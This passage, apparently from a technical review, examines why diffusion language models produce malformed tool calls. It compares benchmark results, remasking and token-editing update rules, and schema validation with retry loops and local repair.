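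One of their examples is a request to search for the song "Shape of You". The right answer was:

```
[play_spotify_song(query="Shape of You")]
```

Fast-dLLM v2 chose the right function and the right song, but between them it wrote:

```
query',':': 'Shape of You'
```

This output seems to mix two notations. Python function calls use `query="…"`, while Python dictionaries and JSON use `"query": "…"`. A model that gives both notations substantial probability and samples several punctuation tokens at once can combine parts of each. One example can't establish that this is the cause, but simple text repairs recovered few of the malformed outputs that Lu and colleagues sampled, so the errors often went beyond a missing bracket.

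### Testing the explanation

The diffusion models tested in *The Bitter Lesson* start from mask symbols and replace these with tokens from the vocabulary, as one of its appendices correctly says. The paper offers several causes for the malformed calls. One, given in another appendix, is that diffusion models refine continuous representations of the whole text and then convert them to discrete tokens, which blurs the structure. This can't be right for the tested models, because they have no continuous draft to convert.

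The paper also attributes format errors to bidirectional attention, which lets every position draw on text to its left and right. It argues that in an autoregressive model, the preceding text determines each structural token. But attention to both sides gives a model more information about a closing bracket. Errors arise when the sampler fixes the bracket and the text it depends on in the same pass, as if they were independent. The paper's main text names this independence assumption and cites earlier work on non-autoregressive models in which it led to uncoordinated labels and wrong word choices. The independence assumption explains the Spotify call much better than bidirectional attention does.

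Still, drawing tokens independently can't explain the whole gap. Lu and colleagues report that dLLM-Var and Fast-dLLM v2 both generated more than 150 tokens per second, yet dLLM-Var had the best tool-calling scores of the four diffusion models and Fast-dLLM v2 got no live call right. Some errors also have nothing to do with simultaneous draws. Among the unconstrained Dream-7B outputs that Dang and Ermon print, one answers in prose where a call was required, and another writes `PerPage` for a field named `perPage`. An autoregressive model could make either mistake. A third output has `ddirected_by` for `directed_by`, with a letter doubled where two tokens join, as you would expect from separate draws.

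The strongest evidence against a basic defect comes from Lu and colleagues' own supplementary runs. They repeated the live single-turn test with three newer methods:

| Model | Method | Live accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | as in the main test | 1.5% |
| Dream-7B | Adaptive Parallel Decoding | 31.4% |
| Dream-7B | Discrete Diffusion Forcing | 34.3% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | as in the main test | 0.0% |
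| Fast-dLLM v2 | Deferred Commitment Decoding | 30.7% |

Adaptive Parallel Decoding uses a small autoregressive model, here with half a billion parameters, to decide how many of the proposed tokens to accept. Deferred Commitment Decoding postpones uncertain tokens until more of the surrounding tokens are fixed. Fast-dLLM v2 had the same weights and bidirectional attention in both of its runs, yet its score rose from zero to almost a third. The model could evidently write correct calls, but the way the sampler committed tokens had prevented it. Lu and colleagues correctly note that a large gap to the autoregressive models remains, as Ministral-8B scored 60% and Qwen3-8B 78%. But a score that changes by 30 points with the decoding method is weak evidence of what diffusion models in general can do.

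### Why Dream-7B scored 1.5% in one study and 63.9% in another

Dang and Ermon tested the same Dream-7B on BFCL's live single-turn calls, also without constraints, and found 63.9% correct. Their other measurements explain much of the difference. They ran the model with two output formats, and either took the most likely token at each position (greedy decoding) or drew tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling).

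| Format requested | Decoding | Matches the schema | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | greedy | 86.7% | 63.9% |
| JSON | sampling | 31.2% | 22.3% |
| Python-style | greedy | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Python-style | sampling | 4.4% | 2.8% |

Changing only the prompt line that specifies the format lowered Dream-7B's score by 41 points. Most of the drop came from calls that didn't match the schema. In every row, 62% to 74% of the calls that did match were correct, so the model chose functions and values about equally well throughout and failed mainly at writing them in the required format. Dang and Ermon reach the same conclusion and report that choosing tokens jointly under the schema nearly closes the gap between the two formats.

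Lu and colleagues asked for Python-style calls with an otherwise identical prompt, so the fair comparison for their 1.5% is 22.4% or 2.8%. The samples also differ, since Dang and Ermon ran all 1,351 live cases and Lu and colleagues ran 140. Lu and colleagues averaged four category scores with equal weight, although two of those categories, in which the model must make several calls at once, contain only 40 of the 1,351 cases. Dream-7B solved three of the 140, and its score would be 3.5% if the categories were weighted by their real size. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 6%, a range that includes 2.8% but is well below 22.4%.

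The results for LLaDA-8B suggest that random sampling does not explain why Lu and colleagues' figures are lower than Dang and Ermon's. In Dang and Ermon's tests with the Python-style format, LLaDA-8B got 50.3% right with greedy decoding and 46.8% with sampling. Lu and colleagues measured 11.6%, or about 22% with realistic weights. Something other than randomness must have lowered LLaDA-8B's score in their tests, and it may have affected Dream-7B as well.

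The most likely explanation is the Fast-dLLM software, which Lu and colleagues used to run both models. It commits all sufficiently confident tokens at once. It also works block by block and reuses stored intermediate results for text outside the current block, so the model's predictions are based on slightly outdated information. Dang and Ermon used each model's standard procedure, which filled 256 positions in 128 steps, or two tokens per step. In Lu and colleagues' test, dLLM-Var was the only one of the four diffusion models that did not run on the Fast-dLLM code, and it had the highest single-turn scores. It had also had extra training, so this is only weak evidence. The published settings don't show whether the parallel commits or the stored results caused more errors.

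The benchmark seems sound. Qwen3-8B scored 78.0% on live calls in Lu and colleagues' sample and 80.1% on the official BFCL leaderboard, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two studies' results differ only for the diffusion models, which depend on many more decoding choices. A figure like 1.5% therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt format and sampler, and changing either would probably change the figure.

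### Current models without constraints

By October 2026, the results for single calls had changed. Cao and colleagues ran their unconstrained BFCL test of DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.2 with two prompts, one that asked for the fields in the schema's order and one that allowed any order. The choice of prompt made almost no difference.

| Model | Calls that match the schema | Correct calls | Tokens per pass |
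|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 89.5–90.3% | 76.4–76.6% | about 8 |
| LLaDA2.2 | 94.9–95.0% | 80.7–80.8% | about 7 |

Both models fix far more tokens per pass than the two that Dang and Ermon allowed, and still write a valid call about 90% of the time or more. This overturns the January verdict's claim that diffusion models can't produce precisely formatted tool calls. It also weakens the claim that they fail as an agent's main model, since LLaDA2.2-flash outscored its autoregressive counterpart on the multi-turn Tau2-bench. The improvement can't be credited to better decoding alone, because DiffusionGemma has three times as many parameters as the models in the January test, LLaDA2.2-flash has more than twelve times as many, and inclusionAI built LLaDA2.2 for agents. Both can also revise a token after writing it, unlike LLaDA-8B.

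The raw output still should not be relied on. Roughly 250 of DiffusionGemma's 2,495 calls and 127 of LLaDA2.2's broke their schema. In the simple model of twenty couplings per call, those counts correspond to failure rates of about 0.5% and 0.26% per coupling, so even very reliable individual choices regularly produce malformed calls. Autoregressive models without a grammar engine can also produce invalid output. The small Llama model that Geng and colleagues tested produced valid output for 90% of function signatures.

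BFCL's schemas are also fairly simple. On real-world schemas from JSONSchemaBench, Cao and colleagues found that only 55.3% of DiffusionGemma's unconstrained outputs and 73.7% of LLaDA2.2's were valid. Those figures cover only schemas that two constrained decoders could both process, which excludes many of the most complicated ones.

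## Remasking and self-correction

LLaDA2.2 and DiffusionGemma can revise tokens they have already written, so they might be able to fix a stray bracket on their own. Researchers use "remasking" and "self-correction" for different procedures. LLaDA-8B never changes a token after writing it, ReMDM turns written tokens back into blanks, LLaDA2.1 overwrites them, and LLaDA2.2 can also insert and delete them.

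### Four update rules

In each denoising step, the network gives every position $i$ of the current draft $x$ a probability distribution $p_i$ over tokens. Let $\hat v_i$ be the most likely token at position $i$, and let M stand for a blank.

LLaDA-8B uses remasking in the weakest sense, since it only postpones its less confident predictions. In the notation of Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, slightly simplified, the rule is

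$$x_i\leftarrow\hat v_i\quad\text{for the }K\text{ blanks with the highest }p_i(\hat v_i).$$

*Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) introduced ReMDM, a sampler that can take a written token back. As Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, describes it, each written token turns back into a blank with probability $\sigma_t$ at every step, whether it is right or wrong. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a targeted rule, which blanks a token if the model now finds it unlikely:

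$$x_i\leftarrow\mathrm{M}\quad\text{if }p_i(x_i)\leq\tau.$$

*Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) presents self-reflective remasking, in which a model called RemeDi learns to predict a confidence score for each position. At each step, the sampler keeps the $K$ highest-scoring positions in the block and masks the rest. $K$ rises towards the full block length, so by the end the sampler keeps even the lowest-scoring tokens.

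LLaDA2.1 overwrites a token without blanking it first. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, use one threshold for filling blanks and another for changing written tokens:

$$x_i\leftarrow\hat v_i\quad\text{if}\quad\begin{cases}x_i=\mathrm{M}\ \text{and}\ p_i(\hat v_i)>\tau_{\text{mask}},\ \text{or}\\ x_i\neq\mathrm{M},\ \hat v_i\neq x_i\ \text{and}\ p_i(\hat v_i)>\tau_{\text{edit}}.\end{cases}$$

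A low $\tau_{\text{mask}}$ gives a fast mode, in which the model writes a rough draft and relies on later edits, while a high one gives a slower mode that favors quality.

LLaDA2.2 adds insertion and deletion, which its developers call Levenshtein editing after the standard count of single edits between two strings. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Replacement*, explain the method and test it on a 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 model. The network can output two extra symbols, DEL and INS. Wherever its top prediction differs from the written token and has a probability of at least $\nu$, the sampler makes one of three changes:

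$$x_i\to\begin{cases}\text{nothing} & \text{if }\hat v_i=\mathrm{DEL},\\ \mathrm{M}\,x_i & \text{if }\hat v_i=\mathrm{INS},\\ \hat v_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

INS inserts a blank before the token, and a later step fills it. An edit shifts the text after it, so the sampler then cuts the block back to its fixed length or pads the end with blanks. Wang and colleagues set $\nu$ to zero, as does inclusionAI in its tests of LLaDA2.2-flash, so the sampler makes every change the model proposes.

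### A broken refund call under each rule

Here is the refund call in simplified tokens, with END for the padding behind it. The draft lacks the opening brace:

```
        1            2            3              4              5             6             7        8       9    10
wanted  {            "order_id":  48213          ,"currency":"  EUR           ","reason":"  Arrived  broken  "}   END
draft   "order_id":  48213        ,"currency":"  EUR            ","reason":"  Arrived       broken   "}      END  END
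```

Because one token is missing, nine of the ten positions now hold the wrong token. LLaDA2.1's rule has to overwrite all nine. If only the first edit passes the threshold, the draft becomes `{48213,"currency":…`, which has the brace but is missing a field name. Blanking doesn't help much, because each blank fills one position, just as a token does, so the sampler would have to blank and rewrite the same nine positions. With insertion, the model outputs INS at position 1, everything moves one place to the right, and the next pass writes the brace.

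The position of the error matters. If the call lacks only its closing brace and nothing but padding follows, one replacement is enough.

The table shows how many changes each rule needs for this fault and two others. In the last row, the draft contains `"notify":true`, a field the schema forbids. The field takes up two tokens after the order number.

| Fault in the draft | Leaving blanks (LLaDA-8B) | Blanking written tokens (ReMDM, RemeDi) | Overwriting (LLaDA2.1) | Inserting and deleting (LLaDA2.2) |
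|---|---|---|---|---|
| `GBP` instead of `EUR` | no repair | 1 blank to refill | 1 replacement | 1 replacement |
| No opening brace | no repair | 9 blanks to refill | 9 replacements | 1 insertion, 1 blank to fill |
| Surplus field | no repair | 8 blanks to refill | 8 replacements | 2 deletions |

JSON allows spaces between its elements, so a model restricted to a fixed length could also remove the surplus field by replacing its two tokens with spaces.

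Wang and colleagues tested the problem on mathematical text by removing or adding one token in blocks that the replacement-only model had written correctly, then counting how often each model restored the exact original. The model with insertion and deletion did so much more often than the replacement-only model, which seldom succeeded. Even with insertion, longer gaps take longer to repair because the model is trained to open at most one blank per gap in each round. A missing three-token field name therefore needs several rounds.

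### Why a model might repair its own calls, and why it might not

The argument that revision will produce valid calls depends on four assumptions. The model must assign low confidence to format errors, or nothing triggers a revision. It must be able to tell from the surrounding text what is wrong. Repeated revision must settle on a valid string, and must do so before the steps run out.

Some evidence suggests that models have low confidence in their errors. In 3,024 coding answers, Wang and colleagues found that the model had tended to be uncertain about the tokens it later edited when it first wrote them. But if the model wrote an error confidently and left it alone, the comparison counted that error among the tokens that needed no edit. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, points out that LLaDA2.1 learned to edit by repairing random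 tokens, whereas the errors in its own drafts are fluent and confident. Extra training on the model's own errors generally raised accuracy and reduced the number of edits. It also made the model less likely to reason correctly and then copy the last digit wrongly, a mistake that no schema would catch in an order number.

Low confidence doesn't always lead to a repair either. Suppose the draft contains `GBP`, and the model gives `GBP` a probability of 0.5, `EUR` 0.3 and `USD` 0.1, as in the earlier example. LLaDA2.1's rule does nothing, because `GBP` is still the top prediction. Yao's remasking method would blank `GBP`, because its probability is below 0.7. But with the rest of the text unchanged, the most likely replacement is again `GBP`. After three attempts, the method reaches its limit for that position and keeps `GBP`. Yao gives a similar example from a sentence about medicine, where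 the model gave the wrong verb, "eat", a probability of 0.41 and the right one, "take", 0.25.

The second premise is context, where diffusion models have an advantage because they can use the text on both sides of an error. This advantage is normally limited to the current block. According to *Targeted Remasking* (2026), LLaDA2.1 normally freezes a block once it has filled every blank and no more edits trigger. If a refund call spans two blocks, the model can't go back to fix a brace in the first. Bie and colleagues offer a mode that reopens earlier blocks, which raised the larger model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.7 to 72.7, though none of the ten tests tool calls. An agent using this mode would have to wait longer before committing its calls, since a block that looks finished could still change.

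A wrong token in the context can also mislead the model. In one failure case, Wang and colleagues inserted the fragment "Ric" before "fiber", and the model overwrote "fiber" to make "Richet" instead of deleting the fragment. In another, they removed the "'s" from "Let's break", and the model left "Let break" unchanged, apparently because the phrase was fluent enough. An invented but plausible field such as `notify` could go uncorrected in the same way.

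The third premise, that revision settles on a valid string, is the weakest. Frković and colleagues note that a sampler that can blank written tokens may loop forever, blanking a token and writing the same one again. They studied WINO, which blanks a written token if the model would give it too low a probability were its position blank. Most of the blanked positions got the same token back. On LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B with blocks of 32 tokens, WINO's best accuracy on mathematics and coding tests was only about half a point higher than the best achieved by leaving uncertain tokens blank in the first place. Two similar methods did no better overall.

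Even a perfect model can alternate between invalid drafts if it revises several tokens at once. In the refund call from the previous section, the draft ends with `Arrived broken""}`, where `"` is one token and `"}` is the next. Suppose the model predicts each token from its neighbours alone and the sampler accepts every change. After `"`, the only valid token is `}`. Before `"}`, the valid tokens are `.` and `!`. The sampler makes both changes in the same pass and produces `Arrived broken.}`, which leaves the string unclosed. In the next pass, the same process turns `.` back into `"` and `}` back into `"}`, restoring the original error. Revising one token per pass would fix this call immediately, but decoding would be slower. Wang and colleagues' decoder records earlier drafts and picks a different token whenever an update would repeat one. This breaks the loop but doesn't steer the draft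 towards a valid call.

Revision can also damage a correct draft. Yao shows LLaDA2.1 overwriting a correct token in a mathematics answer because a wrong one had cleared the threshold. In the last type of failure Wang and colleagues describe, the model removed an inserted word and then a valid word next to it.

That leaves the number of steps. *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (2026) notes that ReMDM can use an arbitrarily large amount of computation, and that earlier work reported better results with more of it. Yao's measurements on LLaDA2.1-mini and GSM8K show what this costs:

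| Revision method | Accuracy | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.28 |
| Overwriting, as released | 89.5% | 0.26 |
| Random blanking, light | 87.1% | 0.43 |
| Random blanking, heavy | 91.3% | 2.88 |
| Blanking below a probability of 0.7 | 91.1% | 0.58 |

An autoregressive model needs one pass per token, so heavy random blanking gives up the main advantage of diffusion. Targeted blanking needs far fewer passes on these answers of about 300 tokens, but it took 2.16 passes per token in a trivia test with answers of about nine tokens. A 30-token refund call is closer in length to the trivia answers, though its punctuation may be easier to predict. In practice, developers limit the number of steps. For example, Wang and colleagues allow at most 16 editing rounds after the last blank is filled.

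Overall, these experiments show that revision helps models trained for it. Yao's targeted blanking beat LLaDA2.1-mini's own editing on 15 of 17 benchmarks, none of which tests tool calls. On Dream-7B and the base version of LLaDA-8B, which had no such training, the method changed GSM8K accuracy by less than a third of a point in either direction.

### Why better averages still don't give a bound

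Even if all four premises hold for most calls, errors can persist, because those that survive one round tend to be the ones the model is confident about, and the editing loop stops as soon as the model proposes no more changes. If the rounds were independent, with 10% of first drafts malformed and each round repairing 60% of the remaining errors, 16 rounds would leave fewer than one malformed call in 20 million. LLaDA2.2 can edit its drafts, but about 5% of its unconstrained calls still broke their schema.

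None of the update rules uses the schema. They compare probabilities with thresholds or with each other, or blank tokens at random. If the network gives the invalid value `GBP` a probability of 0.99 at every step, they can all leave `GBP` in the finished call. A bound has to hold for any set of scores, so revision can raise the validity rate but cannot rule out any invalid string. Ruling one out requires a component that checks the call against the schema, such as a validator that rejects the call and has the sampler blank only the faulty span.

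### What revision does for tool calling

Three studies from 2026 compare tool-calling scores with and without some form of deferral or revision:

| Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned control of when to accept tokens (Zhao and colleagues) | BFCL v3, live | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| Learned control of when to accept tokens (Zhao and colleagues) | BFCL v3, not live | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| Insertion and deletion added to overwriting (Wang and colleagues) | BFCL v3 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
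| LLaDA2.0-flash to LLaDA2.1-flash, quality mode (Bie and colleagues) | BFCL v3 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LLaDA2.0-flash to LLaDA2.1-flash, quality mode (Bie and colleagues) | Nexus function calling | 50.5 | 47.7 |

Wang and colleagues provide the cleanest test of editing, because their two models shared a base and training data. Insertion and deletion raised the average over twelve benchmarks from 54.9 to 57.1, with large gains in coding, but slightly lowered the tool-calling score. Tokens per pass on BFCL also fell, from 9.15 to 6.80. When the sampler filled every blank in a block at once and left all corrections to editing, insertion and deletion improved all twelve scores, but BFCL gained the least, about one point.

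The comparison between LLaDA2.0 and LLaDA2.1 is harder to interpret because LLaDA2.1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, as well as given editing. It still scored lower on Nexus, so adding editing does not automatically improve tool calls.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Decoding*, tested something closer to LLaDA-8B's original remasking. They trained a small network to decide when the sampler should accept each prediction, and left the diffusion model unchanged. Accuracy rose on both parts of BFCL, even though the sampler never revises a written token. The same model weights scored only 57.5 and 52.7 with Fast-dLLM's fixed threshold and stored intermediate results. The small network can also accept whole stretches of familiar tool-call format at once, so timing may not explain all of the gain. Still, the evidence so far on tool calls supports waiting before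 writing a token more strongly than correcting it afterwards.

LLaDA2.2-flash uses reinforcement learning to train editing for agents. Reinforcement learning normally needs the probability of a model's whole output, which a diffusion model cannot compute exactly. For LLaDA2.1, Bie and colleagues instead used an approximation based on a lower bound, which they could calculate for all blocks in parallel. LLaDA2.2 extends this method to insertions and deletions, and uses rewards from simulated agent environments to train error correction over several turns of tool use. This should discourage malformed calls if the environments reject them, but less so if the environments are lenient.

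InclusionAI compares the result with its autoregressive model Ling-2.6-flash:

| Benchmark | LLaDA2.2-flash, score | Ling-2.6-flash, score | LLaDA2.2-flash, tokens per second | Ling-2.6-flash, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | 60.78 | 66.81 | 703.8 | 331.5 |
| Tau2-bench | 80.33 | 76.36 | 592.8 | 334.9 |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 46.21 | 41.12 | not given | not given |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 30.10 | 31.88 | 485.3 | 283.4 |
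| SWE-bench Multilingual | 25.00 | 33.73 | 459.5 | 200.6 |

The diffusion model is roughly 1.7 to 2.3 times as fast, and neither model is better at everything. Ling's Tau2-bench score comes from its own technical report, so the two models may not have run under the same conditions. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of editing, because the models differ in how they generate text and how they were trained.

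These are all task scores and do not measure validity alone. In Cao and colleagues' single-call test, 5% of LLaDA2.2's unconstrained calls broke their schema, and another 14% matched it but were still incorrect. Repairing the format perfectly could therefore have raised the model's score of 81 by at most about 5 points.

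## Validating the finished call and resampling

The simplest way to use the schema is to leave the sampler unchanged, check the finished call, and generate another if the check fails. Developers already do this with autoregressive models. This method needs no access to the model's scores, so it also works with a closed diffusion model such as Mercury 2.

### The retry loop

For the refund agent, the loop looks like this:

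```
repeat up to k times:
    output = generate(prompt)
    if the token limit cut the output off: try again
    call = parse(output)
    if call matches the schema: send call to the tool and stop
send nothing and report the failure
```

Only one line of the program sends anything to the tool, and that line runs only on a call the validator has accepted. The tool therefore receives either a valid call or nothing, whichever model wrote the call.

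This bound depends on the conditions for a gate, which ordinary code can break. One condition is that the validator is at least as strict as the schema. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran a retry loop on nine autoregressive models, using the Python library Pydantic as the validator. In the default mode that Verma used, Pydantic converts types and ignores undeclared fields, so a refund call with an invented `notify` field would pass. That is safe only if the application sends the tool the object Pydantic built, which lacks the field, rather than the model's original text.

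The loop must also fail closed. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) simulates agents playing a game and gives each one ten tries to produce valid JSON, after which the program enters "GREEN" as the agent's choice. This keeps a simulation running, but in a shop the same design could issue a refund that nobody requested. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well Mercury 2 and other models produce random samples, skips the run after five failed retries, which is safer.

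Even a correct loop doesn't ensure that a call arrives, that it arrives in time, or that it is the right call.

### How many tries a request needs

Suppose each try is valid with probability $v$, independently of the others. The probability that $k$ tries produce no valid call is $(1-v)^k$, and the loop makes $(1-(1-v)^k)/v$ tries on average.

| Valid per try | No call after 1 try | After 3 tries | After 10 tries | Average tries, limit of 10 |
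|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 10.5% | 0.12% | almost none | 1.1 |
| 84.7% | 15.3% | 0.36% | almost none | 1.2 |
| 31.2% | 68.8% | 32.6% | 2.4% | 3.1 |
| 21% | 79% | 49.3% | 9.5% | 4.3 |
| 4.4% | 95.6% | 87.4% | 63.8% | 8.2 |

The top row uses the lower of DiffusionGemma's two validity rates in Cao and colleagues' BFCL test. Three of the other rows come from Dang and Ermon, who drew tokens at random on BFCL's live cases: 84.7% for LLaDA-8B writing JSON, 31.2% for Dream-7B writing JSON, and 4.4% for Dream-7B writing Python-style calls. To leave at most one request in a thousand without a valid call, the loop would need four tries at a validity rate of 89.5% and thirty at 21%.

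### Why real retries do worse

The formula assumes that each retry is a new random draw. With greedy decoding, LLaDA-8B starts from the same blanks each time and takes the most likely tokens, so it repeats its error. Its greedy validity rate on live JSON calls was also 89.5%, but any number of retries would leave the failure rate at 10.5%. Random sampling makes retries useful but makes each one less likely to be valid, slightly for LLaDA-8B and drastically for Dream-7B. A sensible loop decodes greedily once and samples only after a rejection. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens, so its tries can differ even if the loop doesn't switch to sampling.

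Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose nine in ten requests have a validity of 98% per try, and one in ten has 13%, the rate at which Geng and colleagues' small Llama model produced valid output for hard GitHub schemas. The average is still 89.5%, but three tries now leave 6.6% of requests without a call instead of 0.12%. Variation between requests always works in this direction, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-v)^k\big]\geq\big(1-\mathbb{E}[v]\big)^k.$$

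Resampling a diffusion model can help much less than its single-attempt success rate suggests. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026) had Dream-Coder write C++ programs for 164 tasks. One attempt solved 34.1% of them and ten attempts solved 55.5%. Ten attempts would have solved 98.5% if each attempt had a 34.1% chance of success on every task. These figures measure whether programs work, not whether their format is valid, but a model that consistently gets a schema wrong would produce the same pattern.

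Evidence from autoregressive models is mixed on whether retrying fixes format errors. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, three models made validation errors in 5% to 7% of rounds and always recovered within three further prompts. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), Sonnet 5 failed validation on 3 of 250 items, and repair requests fixed only one. Even one repeated failure would be unlikely if attempts failed independently at that low rate.

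### Sampling exactly from the valid calls

Blind retries, which rerun the same prompt with the same settings, are a form of rejection sampling and have perfect fidelity. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that one run of the sampler produces the call $y$. The loop sends a valid $y$ on try $j$ if the earlier tries all failed and this one produced $y$, so

$$\Pr[Y=y]=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-v)^{j-1}p(y)=p(y)\,\frac{1-(1-v)^k}{v}.$$

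Dividing by $1-(1-v)^k$, the probability that any call arrives, gives $p(y)/v$. This is the model's distribution restricted to valid calls, and it does not depend on the limit $k$. In the earlier refund example, 75% of the calls that arrive are in euros, whether the loop allows two tries or twenty. The result applies to the whole finished text, so the order in which the sampler filled it in does not matter.

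*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no limit on how many samples the loop may have to reject. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the number of rejections by excluding outputs and prefixes already known to be invalid. This method relies on probabilities computed from left to right, which a diffusion model doesn't supply.

Dang and Ermon call rejection sampling of whole outputs infeasible for diffusion models because so few would pass. This claim is fair for Dream-7B's Python-style calls, which would need at least 23 tries on average, or about nine minutes per call at the 24 seconds per output they measured. But the claim doesn't fit their result for LLaDA-8B, which wrote valid JSON in 84.7% of sampled live cases.

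Rejection sampling also preserves any distortion that parallel drawing introduced. In the earlier example of the closing quote and brace, the network learned to end the call without extra punctuation 40% of the time. Independent draws produce that ending with probability 0.16 and the two other valid endings with probability 0.18 each. After the loop discards the invalid combinations, the ending without extra punctuation makes up only 31% of the remaining calls.

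### Returning the error message

When it retries, the application can tell the model what was wrong, for example that `currency` must be `USD` or `EUR`. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) describes a validator that can accept an answer, request another with a message and a short list of permitted labels, or abort the run. Each retry starts again from the original prompt and adds only the feedback, so failed attempts don't accumulate in the conversation. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* warns that bad tool calls left in the conversation give the model nonsense to build on.

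A rejection message can also convey a rule that the prompt left out. In Verma's pipeline, the prompt didn't mention one check on identifiers, so a model could learn about it only from a rejection and would need luck to pass it on a blind retry.

Error messages often cover only part of the problem. The most common failure in Verma's data was JSON inside a Markdown code fence. Of 681 such outputs, only 48.0% were valid once the fence was removed. The rest also broke a rule about length or permitted characters, but the parser stopped at the fence and did not report it. A model that fixes the reported error can therefore fail again on the next try. The validator could check the JSON inside the fence and report every fault at once, although Verma did not test whether better feedback reduces retries.

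Feedback can also push a model from an invalid call to a valid but wrong one. If the customer paid in pounds, `GBP` was accurate, but the tool doesn't accept it. If the feedback message gives only `USD` and `EUR` as options, the model may pick one of them, so the message should also allow it to make no call.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of this kind of retry for tool calls from diffusion models. In the nearest test, Lu and colleagues had an autoregressive model comment on dLLM-Var's actions in a simulated household. With a comment at every step, dLLM-Var completed three of 134 tasks (2.2%), up from one (0.7%). The diffusion models also tended to repeat failed actions. In one run, Fast-dLLM v2 went to the same cabinet three times in a row, although the simulator had already reported that nothing happened. These results come from old models and a different task, but they give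 little reason to assume that a diffusion model will act on an error message.

Feedback can even damage the format. Shao and colleagues gave two autoregressive code models their test results and one more attempt at the C++ tasks. The share of working programs rose from 59.8% to 64.0% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 30.5% to 31.1% for CodeLlama, but the share that compiled fell by 3.6 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively.

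### Remasking only the rejected span

A diffusion model can fill a gap using the text on both sides, so a retry doesn't have to discard the whole call. The application turns the tokens that failed validation back into blanks and runs a few denoising steps with everything else fixed. The validator then checks the whole call again, so the tool still receives only calls that pass. An autoregressive model would have to rewrite everything from the error onwards.

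In the closing-quote example, local repair removes the distortion that rejection sampling preserves. If the sampler keeps the first of the two tokens and predicts the second again whenever they clash, the three endings appear 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, which matches the distribution the network learned. But local repair is not exact in general, because the text it keeps comes from a failed draft.

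Guo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *DiffPDE*, measured the savings on programs that solve physics equations. They trained Dream-Coder to fill gaps, ran its programs, and used the error reports to locate the faulty lines. They then compared two ways of repairing the same 160 first drafts with the same trained model, allowing up to three repairs each:

| Repair | Programs that ran | Time per repair |
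|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole program | 79 | 64.85 seconds |
| Blanking and refilling the faulty lines | 81 | 0.75 seconds |

The success rates were practically the same, but local repair was about 86 times as fast. It would save less time on a tool call, which is much shorter than a program. Local repair also suited these errors, since more than three quarters of the failed drafts had a local fault.

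The same idea mostly failed on Sudoku. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) took 77 puzzles that LLaDA-8B had got wrong and used the known solutions to blank exactly the wrong cells. The model repaired only 6 puzzles. When they blanked a single wrong cell, the model still gave the old digit an average probability of 0.869, because the remaining text supported it. Blanking part of the reasoning as well raised the number of repaired puzzles to 13 with the best fixed setting.

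The difference probably lies in whether the surrounding text contradicts the error. A missing comma in the refund call should be easy to repair, since nothing else fits between two fields. `GBP` is harder if the model has written in its reasoning that the customer paid in pounds, because that text makes `GBP` likely to be generated again. After a failed local repair, the loop should therefore widen the gap to the whole call, and then to the reasoning before it. Oh and colleagues regenerate whole blocks of 32 tokens, long enough to hold many refund calls, when a trained network predicts that the answer will be wrong. This raised LLaDA-8B's average on five mathematics and coding benchmarks from 35.3% to 43.4%, using 1.9 to 3.5 times as much computation.

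The sampler has to blank the faulty tokens before it predicts their replacements. *NAVIRA* (2026) notes that an earlier method found bad tokens and predicted new ones in the same pass, so the errors influenced their own replacements. Predicting the replacements in a separate pass after blanking made a small model's text more fluent. A missing field also needs extra blanks. When Shao and colleagues' security analyser reports missing code, their sampler inserts blanks at that point. It works during generation, as do the methods that reject individual proposals before the call is finished.

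Neither Guo and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues tested tool calls, and there seem to be no published results for validator-guided remasking on them.

### Repairing the text by rule

Software can also try to fix a malformed call without asking the model again. Lu and colleagues tested three such rules on 100 BFCL outputs from their four diffusion models:

| Rule | Outputs that parse | Correct calls |
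|---|---|---|
| Cut off repeated text at the end | 9 | 8 |
| Keep only the first complete bracketed expression | 20 | 12 |
| Fix malformed Python dictionary syntax | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 21 | 14 |

With all three rules, 79 outputs still didn't parse, and 7 of the 21 that did were wrong, with errors such as a wrong function name or argument value. The rules may not have caused these errors. In Dang and Ermon's tests on BFCL's live cases, at least a quarter of Dream-7B's schema-matching calls were wrong without any repair.

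The stronger objection is that a repair rule can select a call other than the intended one, and the validator can't detect the mistake. Suppose the model writes out a dollar refund while reasoning, notes that the customer paid in euros, and then writes a euro refund with a missing comma. A rule that keeps the first complete bracketed expression sends the dollar refund, which passes every check and leaves no error in the log. Rejecting the output would have required one more try.

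Removing a code fence is much safer because it leaves every character of the call unchanged. A cautious system allows only repairs of this kind, validates the result, and records that it made a change. If a repair would require choosing between possible values, the call should go back to the model.

### Speed and batches of calls

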